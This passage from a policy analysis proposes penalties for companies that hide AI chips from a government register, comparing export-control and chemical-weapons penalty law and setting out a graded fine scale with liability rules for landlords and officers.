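Marginal deterrence also applies to what owners do with hidden chips. If hiding chips already brings the maximum sentence, an owner faces no added punishment for using them in a prohibited training run. Congress should therefore reserve the heaviest penalty for such runs. A lower penalty for concealment alone will deter concealment less, so the lightest penalties should go only to owners who have not hidden anything.

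### The amounts in existing law

ECRA and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act give Congress two quite different models for penalties, and a law on export filings has a useful late fee.

| Violation | Maximum civil fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Any ECRA violation; prison only if willful | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | 20 years |
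| Chemical weapons act: obstructing an inspection | $48,119 for each day | 1 year, if knowing |
| Chemical weapons act: willfully failing to keep records or report | $9,624 | 1 year, if knowing |
| Chemical weapons act: making or possessing a chemical weapon | $100,000, before any inflation adjustment | Any term of years, or life if someone dies |
| Late export filing | $1,740 a day, up to $17,412 | None for lateness alone |

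The inflation-adjusted amounts date from January 2025 and come from *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Agencies normally update these amounts every year, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the government shutdown left agencies without the October 2025 inflation figure they needed.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a willful ECRA violation can also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The Commerce Department can bar a violator from exporting, and after a conviction it can extend a bar of up to ten years to related companies and people. An export ban would have little effect on a start-up that rents out a chatbot domestically. Banning the start-up from monitored facilities would hurt it more, but it might then look for computing power on the black market.

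ECRA's maximum fine is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount matters only for transactions below about $187,000, the price of six H100s in 2025. For a $2 million sale of 64 chips, the maximum is $4 million. But an owner who hides chips it already has may not have made any transaction. The maximum would then be $374,474, less than a fifth of the value of those 64 chips. Leasing causes a similar problem, because Commerce's penalty guidelines generally use the value of the lease. A chip law should base its fines on the market value of the chips.

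The chemical weapons act imposes fines by the day, which gives a company a reason to stop obstructing inspectors. The fines would take 42 days to exceed the value of the start-up's chips. But the daily amount is the same for a cluster of any size, so a company hiding 10,000 H100s could refuse inspectors for almost 18 years before the fines matched the value of its hardware. The government would not wait that long, because the U.S. Code also lets it ask a federal court to order compliance.

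Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that ECRA's fines do not adequately punish or deter, and compared them with fines of about $1.2 million per violation under the arms-export law. A bill described in the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025) would raise ECRA's fixed amount to $1.2 million and its multiple from twice to four times the transaction's value. For a $2 million transaction, only the higher multiple would change the maximum fine. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) described legislation to raise the fines as still pending in September. Like the other bills,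 this one will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it.

### How much a confession is worth

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gives companies a discount for reporting their own violations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* sets the starting point for a settlement, which officials then adjust. These are the maximum starting points for a single violation worth $2 million:

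| Type of case | The company reported it | The government found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1 million | $2 million |
| Egregious, usually because the conduct was deliberate or did serious harm | $2 million | $4 million |

A company that deliberately broke the rules and confessed can therefore face the same starting penalty as one that broke them carelessly and kept quiet. The bureau also treats deliberately not reporting a significant violation as a reason for a harsher penalty. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the rule introducing these changes also removed a cap on starting penalties in ordinary cases.

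Bosch, the German engineering company, received this discount in 2026. Between 2020 and 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold about $72 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required licenses. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, report that Bosch paid a fine of about $36 million. That is half the value of the goods and at most a quarter of what ECRA allowed.

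The Justice Department also declined to prosecute Bosch. Its 2026 policy is to decline if a company reports the violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, and there are no aggravating circumstances. Bosch had not acted willfully, and it agreed to give up about $11.4 million in profit, part of which counts toward the fine. In contrast, Peters says the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials paid the statutory maximum of $252 million.

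Reporting a violation doesn't always prevent charges. Exyte, an engineering company, paid $1.5 million for violations it had reported itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $5,700,060 but points out that the bureau brought a case despite the self-report.

A 50 percent discount on the fine for owners who confess would probably bring in few hidden chips. A company that expects a 20 percent chance of discovery would pay a fifth of the full fine on average if it kept quiet, but half if it confessed. The discount works better for a company like Bosch, which has auditors, many employees who might talk and a criminal case to avoid. The reward for confessing has to be much larger for a small hidden cluster. The draft clause already offers part of that reward by letting owners keep chips they declare before an inspection.

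Owners also need to know which office to tell. Under the Justice Department's policy, a report made only to a regulator generally earns no credit with prosecutors. A declaration to the chip register should earn credit with both regulators and prosecutors.

### Does escalation work?

The most influential argument for starting gently is *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. They describe a pyramid of responses, with persuasion and warnings at the bottom and criminal penalties and the loss of a license near the top. Regulators start at the bottom with most companies and move up when one does not cooperate. The threat of severe penalties makes companies more likely to cooperate while the response is still mild. Commerce's guidelines are similar, running from a no-action letter through warnings and fines to a criminal referral.

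The best evidence for escalating penalties comes from air pollution enforcement. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts serious and repeat offenders on a list of "high priority violators", who face more inspections and larger fines until they fix their problems. In a working-paper version of their study, Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that joined the list after a leak in 2011. When it had another release the next year, the agency doubled its fine. The refinery left the list after investing in better equipment.

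Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this system using seven years of inspections, fines and violations at industrial plants, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. From when plants chose to invest in pollution control, they inferred how costly the plants found investing, paying fines and being on the list. In their simulation, charging every violator the same fine while keeping total fines unchanged raised pollution damage by 164 percent. Keeping damage at its actual level would have required raising fines by 519 percent.

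Escalation saves money in this model because most plants fix the problem while fines are still low. Making fines rise even faster would have had only a small effect, according to the working paper.

These results come from simulations that assume plants correctly predict how regulators will behave, and the data contained little direct information about emissions. The bigger difficulty for a surrender law is that environmental regulators know where the plants are and inspect them regularly, so the penalty for a second violation can deter a refinery. Agents looking for undeclared chips may find a hidden cluster only once, so if they respond with a warning, they may never get another chance to penalize the owner.

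Critics of responsive regulation have raised the same point. In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued that regulators may have to go straight to severe measures when the risk is catastrophic, and that some companies respond more to competitors or their own culture than to the regulator. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory on Australia's competition regulator in 2009. They found little sign that the regulator escalated step by step, and only weak evidence that doing so improved companies' behavior.

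Escalating penalties suit registered owners who make mistakes in their inventories. Someone who hid chips should start near the top of the penalty scale.

### Five steps for the 64 chips

The following scale sets each fine as a share of the chips' value, so the fine rises with each additional chip. The dollar amounts are for the start-up's $2 million cluster. The government would have to prove civil violations by a preponderance of the evidence and crimes beyond a reasonable doubt.

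| Step | State of mind | Maximum civil fine | Maximum prison term | The chips | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | None required | 0.1% a day, up to 2% ($40,000) | None | The owner moves them and keeps title | The company |
| Negligent custody | Lack of reasonable care | 25% ($500,000) | None | The owner usually moves them; forfeiture for repeat violations | The company; a careless landlord |
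| Silence after a written demand | Received the demand | 1% a day, up to 50% ($1 million) | None | Forfeiture, unless the owner declares before an inspection | The company; an officer who ignored the demand |
| Knowing concealment | Knew of the duty and hid the chips | 200% ($4 million) | 5 years | Forfeiture | The company; anyone who knowingly took part, including a landlord |
| Concealment for prohibited training | Also knew that the training was illegal | 400% ($8 million) | 20 years | Forfeiture | The company; anyone who knew of both the hiding and the training |

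Fines should be based on the chips' value on the day the declaration was due, because chips fall in price as they age but remain just as useful for illegal training.

The late fee is modeled on the one for export filings. It has to stay small because the government would rely on the owner's own form to impose it. Negligent custody would cover a company that lost track of its servers, or one that declared 64 chips and then let an employee take some of them. Under the draft clause, the government may choose whether to sue for carelessly undeclared chips, and in a first case it should usually ask only for an order to move them.

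In the third step, when a supplier's records and the register don't match, Commerce would send the start-up a letter asking it to declare or explain its chips within 14 days. The letter must not count as notice of an inspection; otherwise the owner could no longer save the chips by declaring them and would have little reason to reply. Because the letter gives a dishonest owner two weeks to move the hardware, agents who already have evidence that the owner is hiding chips should skip it and get a warrant.

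A prison sentence should require proof that the defendant knew the chips had to be declared. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not registered with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because nothing showed that she knew or probably knew she was required to register. An AI chip is an ordinary product, and an engineer who installs one may not know that the register exists.

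Congress also has to choose who imposes the fines. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department does so itself after a hearing. But in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that someone accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. A fine for concealing chips resembles a fraud penalty closely enough to invite the same challenge. A late fee is safer because it has no close equivalent in the lawsuits that juries traditionally decided. The chemical weapons act divides its fines similarly. An agency judge handles inspection and reporting violations, but the Attorney General has to sue for the $100,000 fine under the U.S. Code's *§ 229. Prohibited activities* and the sections that follow it.

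### Landlords, officers and engineers

The start-up's power use would not alert the data center operator that rents out the cage, and the operator could not reasonably be expected to open customers' machines. But it could easily ask every customer to sign a statement that the space contains no undeclared cluster. The operator would not be liable if the start-up lied, but it would be negligent if a technician reported AI servers with false labels and the manager did nothing.

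A fine based on the chips' value could be out of proportion to a landlord's role. If a landlord rents out a data center cage for $100,000 a year, a $500,000 fine would equal five years' rent. The law should cap the fine for a negligent landlord at twice the annual rent.

Officers should be personally liable if they took part in hiding chips or received a demand and ignored it. Congress could also hold them liable for violations they merely had the authority to prevent, but that rule would be a poor fit for a law that depends on people coming forward. The Supreme Court upheld a conviction on that basis in *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned a supermarket chain's president and rodents in a warehouse. The rule would encourage chief executives to pay attention to their inventories, but it would also give an executive who discovered an old violation a personal reason to keep it quiet.

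Engineers who knowingly ran the hidden cluster would be liable too, but they are usually more useful as witnesses. Prosecutors should be ready to promise early not to charge them if they testify about who gave the orders.

> (r) *Civil penalties.* Each civil penalty is a share of the chips' market value at the declaration deadline. After offering a hearing, the Department may impose penalties for late declarations and for ignoring its demands. For any other violation, the government must sue in federal court.
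>
> (s) *Landlords and officers.* A data-center operator is not negligent if it has a signed statement from its customer that the space holds no undeclared cluster, and has no reason to doubt that statement. An operator's penalty for negligence may not exceed twice the annual rent of the space. A company may not pay an officer's penalty or insure against it.
>
> (t) *Coming forward.* If a company declares hidden chips in time for subsection (c) to protect them, its only penalty for hiding them is to give up the profit from their undeclared use. A company that declares more than 90 days late also owes this profit unless it proves that it hid nothing. This subsection does not excuse prohibited training.

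### When to prosecute as well as sue

Prosecutors should normally bring a criminal case alongside the in rem action if agents find chips with false labels and know who ordered them. The same applies if the start-up used the cluster for prohibited training, or if it leased its chips and cannot pay a fine, since only a prosecution would then be a serious penalty for the founder.

Prosecutors should not file criminal charges when the owner came forward, or when the only evidence of knowledge is one ambiguous email. A weak criminal case can also delay a strong civil one while the chips lose value. If the suspects are abroad and unlikely to return, an indictment can still restrict their travel, but the government should sue for the chips without waiting for a criminal trial.

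The government can impose civil fines first without losing the chance to prosecute. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), bank regulators had fined three bankers and barred them from the industry before prosecutors indicted them over the same loans. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution was not double jeopardy, because Congress had meant the earlier penalties to be civil.

The two sets of officials should still agree on a total penalty. Commerce's guidelines allow a smaller civil penalty when a company is receiving a heavy criminal one, and a larger civil penalty when it is not. In the Bosch case, the Justice Department likewise cited the size of Commerce's fine as one reason not to prosecute.

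### How the scale could misfire

Some owners may treat a fine as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. When six centers began charging parents a small fine for late pickups, the number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have concluded that they were buying extra care.

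A late fee for chips could have the same effect. If the start-up's chips last four years, using them secretly earns it about $250,000 more a year than surrendering them would. It could plan to hide them for two years, declare them just before it expected an inspection, and pay $40,000 on a gain of $500,000. Subsection (t) also takes the $500,000, so the start-up ends up no richer than an honest owner. Coming forward would still be cheaper than a 20 percent risk of a $4 million fine and the loss of the chips. But Commerce would have to estimate the profit from a company's own records, which may be incomplete.

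Penalties can also be so harsh that juries and prosecutors avoid applying them. When stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was punishable by death in England, juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings. Prosecutors today can avoid a long sentence by accepting a plea to a lesser offense, as they seem to have done with Hsu's plea to a filing offense. The lower penalties for chip violations need to be light enough for officials to impose routinely. Otherwise, careless owners will learn that they can ignore the register without consequence.

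The penalties are likely to burden small holders most. ECRA's fixed amount would equal 70 percent of the value of a 17-chip cluster but about 0.1 percent of the value of a 10,000-chip one. Setting the penalty as a share of the chips' value would remove that difference but leave others. For example, Bosch added 66 people to its trade-compliance staff as part of its remediation, and a start-up with ten employees cannot earn credit that way. Commerce's guidelines let officials consider a company's size and suspend a fine it cannot afford. For a small owner's first mistake, the best response is probably a warning and help with moving the chips. Being small should not excuse an owner who has hidden chips, because small clusters are the hardest to find.
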